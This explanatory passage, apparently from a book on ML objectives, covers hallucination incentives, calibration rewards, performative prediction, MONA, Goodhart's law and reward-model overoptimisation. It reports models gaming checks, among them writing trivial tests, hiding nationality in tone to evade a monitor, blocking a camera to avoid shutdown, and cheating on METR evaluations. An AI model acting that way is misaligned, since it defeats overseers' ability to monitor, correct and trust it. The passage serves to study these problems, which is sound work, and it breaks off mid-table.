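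Test scores don't enter the gradient, and OpenAI accepts that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". They affect models indirectly, because developers use scores to choose between data sets, training methods and finished models. But when developers use right-or-wrong grading as the reward in reinforcement learning, the grades change the parameters directly. In the reward update described earlier, a guess that is right 30% of the time gets a higher reward than the average, and "I don't know" gets a lower one, so training makes guessing more likely.

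### Telling the model how it will be scored

In 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested whether stating the scoring rule in the question would change models' behaviour without retraining. They gave the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some runs used the question alone, and others added a note on how much credit the model would get for abstaining.

Claude Opus 4.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly without a note and 46% with one instructing it to make its best guess. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised Grok 4's average score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models also abstained more often as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still had negative average scores, so a system that always abstained would have scored higher.

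The experiment also tested a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. When the question didn't mention scoring, this lowered accuracy for all four models, in GPT-5's case from 49% to 42%. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore reject the method. With a penalty of 1, however, the same answers raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the note stated the rule, the method helped at every penalty, including zero. But at zero the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so that gain came from a different method.

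### Adding calibration to the reward

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the training objective itself. Their models give an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1, and the reward is

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The added part is the Brier score. A right answer with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer with full confidence earns −1. At 50% confidence, a right answer earns 0.75 and a wrong one −0.25.

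A model can't get a higher expected reward by choosing an answer that is easy to be honest about over a better one. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the model reports q = p, the expected Brier penalty is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The expected reward is the chance of being right minus this penalty, p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The best policy is therefore to give the answer most likely to be right and report honestly how likely that is.

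Cross-entropy works well as a loss for pretraining, but it would not work in place of the Brier score in this reward, even though both are proper. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would have an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.61 = −0.31, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would get 0. When its chance of being right is below about 65%, the model would score better by being wrong on purpose. This is a small case of reward hacking, in which a system scores well by means its designers did not intend. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes the problem to cross-entropy having no upper limit.

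Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in two settings. The first used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions. The second used 15,000 mathematics problems. They tested the models on similar questions and on other question sets, such as trivia and science. The table gives accuracy, then calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers across ten bands of confidence.

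| Training questions | Test questions | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | With calibration term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37 | 62.1%, 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other sets | 53.3%, 0.40 | 53.9%, 0.46 | 56.2%, 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 56.1%, 0.39 | 72.9%, 0.26 | 72.7%, 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other sets | 47.8%, 0.45 | 52.5%, 0.49 | 50.9%, 0.25 |

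Changing the reward had little effect on how often the model was right but a large effect on how well its confidence matched its accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the ordinary reward left the model worse calibrated than before training, while adding the calibration term roughly halved the calibration error to 0.21, which is still large. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

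The model trained with the new reward also wrote an analysis of its own uncertainty, but most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model trained with the ordinary reward was asked for the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. Without the analysis, the error of the model trained with the new reward rose to just 0.09.

Much of the new reward's benefit was also available without changing the objective of the model that answers. Damani and colleagues kept the ordinary reward and trained a second model to judge whether the first one's answers were right. The best such classifier reached 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.10 on mathematics, and it came within 0.03 of the new reward on the unfamiliar questions. In mathematics it was also better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its main drawback is that it requires running two large models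 instead of one.

### Errors that a new loss won't fix

Some errors have little to do with the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. The model receives text as tokens, such as "EEP" and "SEE", rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D. A larger penalty for errors might have led DeepSeek-V3 to abstain, but it would not have changed how the model receives text.

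Models also hallucinate less when they can search for documents, but right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful. Kalai and colleagues write in their 2026 paper that further progress may depend "as much on what we measure as on what we build". They want developers to change how the main tests are scored, because additional hallucination tests would have little influence alongside dozens of others that reward guessing.

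Even if the scoring changes, someone still has to decide how bad an error is. Inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the weight limit of a lift, so no single penalty suits both. Kalai and colleagues avoid the problem by stating a penalty in each question, and they accept that the figures may be somewhat arbitrary. They also acknowledge that, outside tests, people rarely say how confident they want a model to be before it answers.

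## How do the permitted interactions between components change behaviour?

The parts of a learning system affect each other by passing values forward when the system runs and corrections back during training. Designers can allow or block either kind of interaction without changing the loss, and training will then produce a different system. Parts can also affect each other through the world outside the network, because many systems act on people or other programs and later receive the results as new inputs.

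### Routes inside one network

Suppose a network detects cracks in black-and-white photographs of walls, each 100 × 100 pixels. If a unit in the first layer receives the whole photograph, it needs 10,000 weights, and a crack in the top left corner involves different weights from the same crack in the bottom right. In a convolutional layer, each unit receives only a small patch, such as 3 × 3 pixels, and all the units use the same nine weights. Whatever the layer learns about cracks in one corner then applies everywhere. However, two distant pixels can't affect the same unit until many layers later.

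Attention, the central component of a transformer, lets each token draw on other tokens, with weights that the network calculates from the tokens themselves. GPT models add a fixed mask that blocks information from later tokens. Without the mask, a model in training could copy the next token from its input instead of predicting it. Its loss would be almost zero, but it would be useless for writing, because the next token doesn't exist until the model produces it.

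Designers can also block corrections while letting values through. In the earlier network that multiplied its input by a and then by b, the slopes were −2 for a and −12 for b. Placing a "stop-gradient" between the two multiplications leaves the output and the slope for b unchanged but makes the slope for a zero, so training can correct the error only by raising b. *Gradient Routing* (2024) blocks corrections in this way to control which parts of a network learn from which data.

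A generative adversarial network depends on this kind of control. Its generator turns random numbers into images, and its discriminator estimates the probability that an image is a real photograph. Training adjusts the discriminator to tell the two apart and the generator to produce images that the discriminator misclassifies. The generator's corrections are calculated by working back through the discriminator to find how each image should change, but they must not alter the discriminator's weights. Otherwise, the discriminator would be trained to rate every image as real, and the generator could succeed without improving.

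### Two Pong players

The generator and the discriminator have opposed objectives by design. In *Multiagent cooperation and competition with deep reinforcement learning*, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) varied how opposed two learners' objectives were. Each learner controlled one paddle in the video game Pong, saw only the screen and was connected to the other only through the game. Their architecture stayed the same. A player that missed the ball always received −1, while the reward for getting the ball past the other player ranged from +1, as in the normal game, to −1.

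The figures below come from Tampuu and colleagues' 2015 preprint of the same title. They are averages over ten games after training.

| Reward for scoring | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per paddle hit | Frames before the next serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7.2 | 0.87 | 114 |
| +0.5 | 6.9 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0 | 4.3 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.5 | 6.2 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 410 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 655 | 0.01 | 393 |

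With a reward of −1 for both players whenever the ball went out, the players often moved to the top edge of the screen and hit the ball horizontally back and forth. Players occasionally make random moves, and at the edge a random move can displace a paddle in only one direction. The averages for the last two rows vary widely between games (655 ± 543 in the last row) because the players didn't always reach this arrangement.

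The change was also abrupt. In theory, keeping the ball in play forever is the best strategy whenever the reward for scoring is negative. But at −0.5, a player that is likely to miss soon does better to score first, because it then loses half a point instead of a whole one. This reason to compete weakens as the reward approaches −1 and disappears at −1.

The reward was intended to keep the ball in play, but it also taught the players to stop serving. Once scoring earned zero or negative reward, a new rally could only lower a player's total reward. The roughly 400 frames in the table are about how long it takes for a random action to restart the game.

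The 2017 paper also changed the learner's opponent while keeping the normal reward. One network trained against another learner, and a second trained for the same amount against Pong's built-in opponent. The first then beat the second by an average of 21–2. The second had learned to exploit an apparent weakness in the built-in opponent. On average, it lost to all four new hand-coded opponents, while the first beat three and lost narrowly to the best.

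### Predictions that change the outcome

A forecasting model can affect its future inputs, as a Pong player does, though designers often assume it doesn't. This effect is called performativity, which means that a model's predictions change the world that determines its score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a system that predicts the fastest route to a destination. If enough drivers follow the prediction, the route becomes congested and the prediction is wrong. *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces the research area to a 2020 paper by Perdomo and colleagues.

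Ordinary training assumes that cases come from a fixed source. With performativity, the source depends on the model's parameters:

Risk(θ) = average of ℓ(Z; θ) over cases Z from D(θ)

Here Z is a case with its features and label, and D(θ) is the population of cases that results from using the model with parameters θ.

Suppose a property website shows the chance that a house will sell within a month, and buyers hurry to view houses with a high figure. If the site shows q, the true chance becomes 0.2 + 0.6q. When it shows 90%, only 74% of the houses sell, so its next version shows 74%. Then about 64% sell, and further retraining brings the figure towards 50%, where the forecast matches the share of houses that sell. A model that shows 50% is performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces leaves it unchanged. Its average Brier score is 0.25.

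However, if the site always shows 100%, 80% of the houses sell and the score improves to 0.20. (Always showing 0% gives the same score.) The performative optimum is the model with the lowest loss when its effects on outcomes are included, and *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) notes that its loss is never higher than a stable model's. In this example, the optimum is a false forecast that makes the outcome more predictable. Normal retraining doesn't find it because each round fits the latest sales as though the forecast hadn't affected them.

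Maier and colleagues point out that performativity makes the objective change as training changes the parameters, and that the effect grows with the system's power to change its surroundings. Performativity can be useful, as when a good collision warning causes the driver to brake and so makes its own prediction false.

### The same loss with a different training set-up

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested when learners discover that they can improve their scores by changing their own inputs. An incentive to do this is present if doing so would raise the score. The paper calls the incentive revealed if a learner with unlimited capacity and experience would learn to act on it, and hidden if the learner wouldn't.

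One test is a game that an agent plays against its own past choices. In each round it either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5 a round, and one that always cooperates averages 0. Training counts only the current round, so the agent should defect. Cooperating counts as failure because the agent accepts a lower reward now to change its later situation. In a second test, a model predicts two random numbers that average zero. Predicting more than 0.5 for one of them is a mistake, but it makes the other easier to predict next time.

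Simple learners almost always passed both tests. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The loss and rewards stayed the same, but learners in large populations often failed. A learner that had recently cooperated was in a better position when the learners were compared, so training copied its parameters. The equivalent on the property website would be to run twenty versions of the model in twenty cities and keep copying the ones with the best Brier scores, which would spread the versions that exaggerated.

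A further change to the set-up, called "context swapping", reduced cooperation to nearly the level of simple learners. The learners rotate through copies of the environment, so the benefit of one learner's sacrifice goes to the next learner to arrive. With ten learners and a comparison after every step, however, cooperation remained as high as 20%.

The failure also occurred without copying the best learners. Krueger and colleagues trained a single agent with Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, and gave future rewards no weight. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time. It usually repeated its last action, so much of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when rewards were higher. Its estimate of the value of cooperating therefore included a benefit that came from the previous action.

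The last experiment simulated a news recommender. Showing readers an article always increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further, and the mix of readers faster. At equal accuracy, it caused more change than ordinary training only above 60% accuracy. Context swapping did not work well here. The simulation had these effects on readers built in, so it shows that a training method can increase them but not how large they are on real news sites.

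### Removing the reward for an influence

Penalising unwanted influence directly would require someone to specify which changes in a reader's opinions are bad. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing the reward for the influence instead. The paper calls a part of the world, such as political beliefs, "delicate" if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action.

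The method starts from a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent has an incentive to control something only if a route runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. A path-specific objective cuts the route by scoring each action as if the delicate part had developed the way it would have after some default action:

ordinary score of action a = U(a, Z(a))

path-specific score of action a = U(a, Z(default))

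Here U is the total reward and Z is the delicate part of the world.

In the first example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. An agent with the path-specific objective calculates its reward as if the person stays on the path whatever it does. Pushing the person and taking the short path is therefore worth nothing, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

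A large penalty for pushing would also work here, but only because the example is simple enough for the designer to think of it. If the person falls in for some other reason, the path-specific agent sensibly takes the short path. When the agent had a 10% chance of acting randomly at each step, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the opening, which raised its average reward to 1.43.

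Farquhar and colleagues also reran the news simulation, treating readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the site. Readers' interests drifted more slowly than with the ordinary objective, accuracy was about the same, and training time rose by less than 15%. Interests still drifted because showing people articles they like changes their interests whether or not the system gains from the change. Even random recommendations caused some drift.

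The method therefore requires the delicate part to be stable, meaning that ordinary side effects are unlikely to harm it. If the articles that interest a person most also radicalise them, a system would radicalise that person even with no incentive to do so. Designers also need to estimate what would have happened after the default action. When effects extend over several steps, experiments alone generally can't provide this estimate, so it depends on a simulation or further assumptions.

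Applying this to measured happiness would be difficult. If the designers blocked every way the system could affect people's feelings, it would have nothing to optimise. They would have to let it raise happiness through better housing, for instance, but not through lower expectations, although both lead to the same answer in a survey.

### Approving one step at a time

Some routes to a high reward take several steps, with an early action that makes a later reward easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, block these routes by shortening the period over which training counts rewards. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the two methods maximise different quantities:

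ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

MONA: reward now + approval now

The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later. The agent can therefore learn long plans, but only ones whose steps look useful to the overseer. An action that secretly prepares a later trick gets no extra reward.

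In the first MONA experiment, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. It received one reward for correct tests and another for the share of tests that its code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write correct but trivial tests, such as a set that all had the same answer. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on separate, better tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower, but its code did better on the separate tests. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in the length of time over which training counted them.

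In the second experiment, the model rewrote simulated loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each one from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The data were biased so that nationality always predicted the "correct" decision, but comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model passed the monitor but scored higher than was possible without knowing the nationality. It had learned to signal nationality through the tone of its rewrites, for example by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did about as well as was possible without the nationality, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

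The approval must not depend on what happens afterwards. In one variant, a frozen copy of the model completed each application, and the result was used as the approval. The hidden signals returned because the model learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries.

A third experiment used a grid in which an agent pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the task after the first box unless the agent blocks its view, which lets it collect a second reward. Agents with a long horizon learned to block the camera, and those trained with MONA did not. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reran the public code and confirmed the difference for agents based on neural networks. The original experiment also tested noisy approval. Agents then needed a longer horizon to perform well, which made them more likely to block the camera.

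MONA prevents an agent from learning bad strategies, but also good ones whose value the overseer can't see. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. They doubt that an agent trained with MONA could have learned it. They also did not recommend the method for the systems of 2025, whose failures they considered limited and usually detectable.

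MONA also does not prevent tricks that need only one step. In the programming task, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. Each step therefore has to be small enough for an overseer to judge properly, and a single step such as a new tax or a change to every school would be hard to judge.

The Q-learning agent that cooperated against its designers' expectations was also trained without regard to future rewards, but those rewards still influenced it through its habits. Similarly, developers who trained several models with MONA and kept the one with the best long-term results would be selecting for the later rewards that the method is supposed to leave out.

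## What happens when the objective is only nearly right?

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they optimise a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real goal. In the MONA programming task, the proxy was the share of tests passed and the goal was code that worked. Survey answers about happiness would also be a proxy. A proxy may track its goal closely in ordinary conditions but stop doing so once a system optimises it hard, a tendency known as Goodhart's law.

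In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". His remark does not specify how much pressure is too much, or whether the goal then stops improving or gets worse. Both depend on why the proxy and the goal diverge.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

*Embedded Agency* (2019) lists four mechanisms, following a classification by Manheim and Garrabrant. For example, a teacher might grade essays by length because longer essays have usually been better.

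Regressional Goodhart happens because the correlation between the proxy and the goal is imperfect. The longest essay in the class is probably good, but less good than its length suggests, since some of that length is wordiness. Extremal Goodhart happens when optimisation goes beyond the range where the correlation held. Essays may improve with length between 500 and 1,500 words, but a 40,000-word essay is probably not the best one. Causal Goodhart happens when changing the proxy doesn't change the goal. Good students write more because they know more, so telling a weak student to add two pages won't teach him anything. Adversarial Goodhart happens when someone games the proxy on purpose, as when students find out that the teacher grades by length and paste in paragraphs from an encyclopaedia.

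The regressional mechanism is the mildest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out a simple case in which the proxy equals the true quality plus independent noise that averages zero, and both follow a bell curve:

expected true quality = average + (proxy score − average) × V / (V + N)

Here V is the variance (a measure of spread) of the true quality and N is the variance of the noise. If V and N are equal, an essay that scores 2 points above average has an expected quality only 1 point above average. But a higher score still means a better essay on average. Quality would fall as the score rises only if another mechanism were at work or the noise were of a different kind.

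### Over-optimising a learned reward

People can't grade every answer a chatbot gives during training, so developers collect comparisons in which people pick the better of two answers and train a reward model to predict those choices. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao and colleagues studied how much developers can optimize a chatbot for that score before its answers get worse.

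Because human labels are expensive, Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model to score well on one of these smaller models, and used the gold model to check the quality of its answers. The scores from the smaller model kept rising, while the gold scores rose at first and later fell.

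To measure how far training had moved the language model, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same answers:

KL = Σ p(answer) × log( p(answer) / q(answer) )

Here q is the starting model and p is the trained one. If the starting model says "yes" to a question half the time and training raises this to 90%, the KL divergence is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. It is zero if training changes nothing, and large if the trained model often gives answers that the starting model almost never gave. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold scores under reinforcement learning fitted this curve:

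true reward = d(a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. The table uses a = 1 and b = 0.5.

| d | 1 | 2 | 2.72 | 4 | 6 | 7.39 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 1 | 4 | 7.4 | 16 | 36 | 54.6 | 81 |
| True reward | 1.00 | 1.31 | **1.36** | 1.23 | 0.62 | 0 | −0.89 |

The slope of the curve is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1. With these constants, the peak is at d = 2.72. The reward returns to zero, its level before training, when log d = a/b, which gives d = 7.39. Further training makes the model worse than it was at the start.

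Larger reward models had a smaller b, while a hardly changed. Lowering b from 0.5 to 0.4 would move the peak from 2.72 to 4.48 and raise its height from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues attribute the b term mainly to extremal Goodhart, because training moves the answers away from the kind the reward model learned to judge. Surprisingly, a larger language model did not over-optimise more: models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, though these were the only two sizes tested.

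Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the reward model rates highest. The curve for this method was d(a − bd). They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning produced far more KL divergence for the same improvement, so KL divergence is unsuitable for comparing the two methods.

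Gao and colleagues considered these GPT-3 models too weak for adversarial Goodhart and warned that the curves might not hold for more capable systems. The experiment also leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. In a separate, earlier experiment, a robotic hand trained on human feedback learned only to look as if it was grasping a ball.

### What newer work changed

The exact formula now looks less important than the general shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to methods that train a language model on preference data without a separate reward model, and used GPT-4 as the judge. The formula fitted well, but a plain quadratic in d fitted about equally well.

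The larger change concerns data. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped, but they had no clean rule for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly in proportion to

√( min(log M, K) )

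The reasoning is similar to that for choosing the best of many random draws. The best of N draws from a bell curve is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average when N is large, so each further improvement takes many more draws. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so the data can't identify an answer better than the best of those. The KL limit also restricts the search, because choosing the best of N answers requires roughly log N of KL divergence.

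The smaller of the two quantities sets the limit. If K is far below log M, some of the data goes to waste, and if it is far above, the model risks exploiting errors in the reward model. For 300,000 comparisons, log M is about 12.6. (The full theory reduces this when comparisons for one question are of little use for others.)

Aouad and colleagues tested the part about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, imitations of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. With noise-free labels, the square-root formula accounted for 97 to 99% of the variation in peak true reward. For the smallest imitation, however, plain log M fitted almost as well (99.0% against 99.2%), so the test could not distinguish between them. Under either formula, adding data helps little. If the gain followed the square-root formula exactly, 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only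 about 40%.

So the 2022 curve does not always peak at the same distance from the starting model. But the new rule still needs testing with human labels and real training, because Aouad and colleagues only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed model had already written.

### What the objective leaves out

A reward model at least scores the whole answer, but other objectives leave out things that people value, often because those things are hard to measure. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why a system may reduce the features its objective omits, even though the objective doesn't penalize them.

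Their example is a recommendation system whose designers value four things: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100. The first two are easier to measure, so the designers ask the system to maximise only those. The starting amounts in the table are invented, and no amount can go below zero.

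| Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | **20** |
| 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy and the total rise together, because revenue and quality start out scarce. After the middle row, each further gain in the proxy lowers the total.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles at a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the system could still trade some of it for more of a measured feature, so the optimisation would not have settled. They also prove that total value can fall below any chosen level if at least one omitted feature can fall far enough.

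These results assume that people want more of every feature, that all the features compete for the same limited resources, and that the system keeps going until the proxy is as high as possible. The second result also requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. This is true, for example, if each increase in a feature matters less than the last and increasing a feature always uses up resources. The theorems would not cover a site where higher revenue itself improved well-being.

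They also suggest two remedies. One is to hold the omitted features constant, which is hard when nobody has a full list of them. The other is to let people revise the proxy regularly and include whatever matters most at the moment. In the table, the proxy would include revenue and quality until all four amounts reach 5, at which point trading one for another gains nothing more. This works only if the system changes the world slowly compared with how often people check it, and doesn't waste resources or stop people from changing the proxy. If it might waste resources, the only safe choice in the worst case is to switch it off immediately.

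An objective that rewards something extra can be as harmful as one that leaves something out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that passes through a useful intermediate state on the way to its goal. Suppose the agent earns 1,000 points each time it reaches the goal and then needs about 100 steps to reach it again, so it averages about 10 points a step. If the designers mistakenly give it 50 points for each step in the intermediate state, it scores more by staying there forever, even though 50 points is only a twentieth of the reward for the goal.

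### Rare but very large errors

Whether a small average error is safe also depends on how large the largest errors are. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) models the proxy as the goal plus an error and examines what happens to the goal when someone accepts only the options with the highest proxy scores. The result depends on the error's tail, meaning how quickly larger errors become rarer. Human height has a light tail, since nobody is ten times as tall as average, while wealth has a heavy tail, since a few people have many thousands of times the average.

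Suppose there are 10,000 possible policies whose true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The proxy gives the correct value for all but ten, chosen at random, which it overrates by between 2 and 8 points. The correlation between proxy and true value is about 0.87, which most people would consider good.

| Policies accepted | All 10,000 | Top 1,000 | Top 100 | Top 20 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
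| Average true value | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Moderate selection works very well, but under strict selection the ten highest-scoring policies are no better than a random choice, because an extreme score is far more likely to come from an extreme error than from an extremely good policy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results like this for errors that follow a power law, a common kind of heavy tail. When the goal has an upper limit, the average true value rises as selection gets stricter, then falls back to where it started. Near the top, a higher score can indicate a worse option. With bell-curve errors, the proxy only becomes less informative, and does so very slowly. As a rough guide for heavy tails, they calculate that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 becomes risky once someone accepts fewer than the top 14% of options. Safely accepting only the top 1% would require a correlation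 of 0.99995.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang illustrate the danger of a nearly right objective with a simulated recommender that learns from what users say they want. The designers' test underestimates how quickly past recommendations change users' tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the recommender, test scores and true scores had a correlation of 0.8. The version that did best on the test had a true score of 986, while the highest true score was 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't regard such a simple model as strong evidence about real platforms.

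Most of their proofs assume that the size of the error does not depend on the true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop this assumption. In one of their examples, large errors occur mostly where the true value is low, so optimising the proxy drives the true value towards its minimum. It falls faster when the tail is lighter, the opposite of the earlier pattern. Heavy tails are therefore a warning sign, but designers also need to know where the large errors occur.

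### Stopping early and staying close

If the true reward rises before it falls, designers could stop training near the peak, but they can't see the true reward. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in small simulated worlds, such as grids and trees, where they could calculate everything. They generated pairs of true and proxy rewards of varying similarity. Over-optimisation, in which the true reward fell after a peak, occurred in 19.3% of 30,400 trials.

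Their explanation is geometric. An agent's behaviour is a point in a many-sided solid, and the point's coordinates are how often the agent takes each action in each situation. Each reward function corresponds to a direction. If the directions of the proxy and the true reward are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both rewards. When the agent reaches a face of the solid, it has to move along that face, and this new direction may lower the true reward.

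Designers who know the largest possible angle between the two rewards can stop optimizing once the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below a threshold that depends on that angle. This rule prevented the fall in every trial, but it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type of environment. The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any reward within that angle might start to fall, even if the true one would have kept rising. If designers underestimate the angle, the rule no longer guarantees that the true reward won't fall.

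Chatbot developers more often keep the trained model close to the starting one by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the two models. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not increase the true reward for a given KL divergence, although they thought this result might depend on their training settings.

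Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors have a heavy tail. Suppose the starting model gives a certain nonsensical answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly awards it 1,000 points. A model that gives this answer 1% of the time gains about 10 points on average, with a KL divergence of only about 0.08. The other 99% of its answers can stay unchanged. With light-tailed errors this doesn't happen, and loosening the penalty can raise the true value without limit. The reward models Kwa and colleagues examined appeared to have light tails, but they expect that future sources of reward may not.

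Another option is to collect new comparisons during training. Under the 2022 curve with a = 1 and b = 0.5, a single run to d = 4 has a true reward of 1.23. Four runs of length 1, each with a freshly trained reward model, would reach a true reward of 4. The calculation, which follows Gao and colleagues' method, assumes that the distances add up and that each new reward model is as good as the last. It also can't be extended to ever shorter runs, because Gao and colleagues expect the curve to fail when runs are very short.

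### Reward hacking in current models

Test scores are proxies too, and current models sometimes raise them by cheating. In June 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. The result depended on how METR scored the attempts in which the model cheated, and was longer if they counted as successes than if they counted as failures. In August 2026, after an incident during an evaluation, METR concluded that the OpenAI agents involved seemed to have acted mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

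In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe most reward hacking in earlier research as benign, but argue that this will change as systems become more capable. They consider fixed objectives that score only outcomes. A robot with random, untrained controls would just fall over, which is useless but safe, whereas a superintelligent robot maximising a random objective might rearrange the world to satisfy that objective. In their model, the danger therefore comes from the system's competence, and avoiding it would require more information about people's preferences than designers could realistically supply.

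The argument assumes that almost all possible outcomes are worth far less to people than the present state of the world, so a capable system that pursues the wrong objective is likely to produce a bad outcome. It also assumes that the objective stays fixed, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy is to keep revising it. Marklund and colleagues propose limiting the system's capabilities instead, and prove that, under their conditions, the right limit both avoids catastrophe and produces valuable results.

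## Does a trained system pursue the objective it was trained on?

Trained systems never score quite as well on their objective as they could, and in unfamiliar conditions they may competently do something other than optimise it. So even a perfect objective might not be enough to produce a system that does what people want. It would be enough if a system were "defined by its objective" in the strong sense, meaning that it pursues whatever quantity its designers trained it to optimise.

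### Three sources of error

The Objective Satisfaction Assumption, the precise version of the strong reading, requires a trained model to do at least as well as any other function on the cases it will meet after training. Maier and colleagues measure how far a model falls short of this with a standard formula from statistics:

loss of the trained model − lowest possible loss = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error

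All the losses in this formula are averages over new cases. The table applies it to the house-price formula, with invented losses.

| Formula | Average loss on new houses | Error added |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible function of any kind | 10 | |
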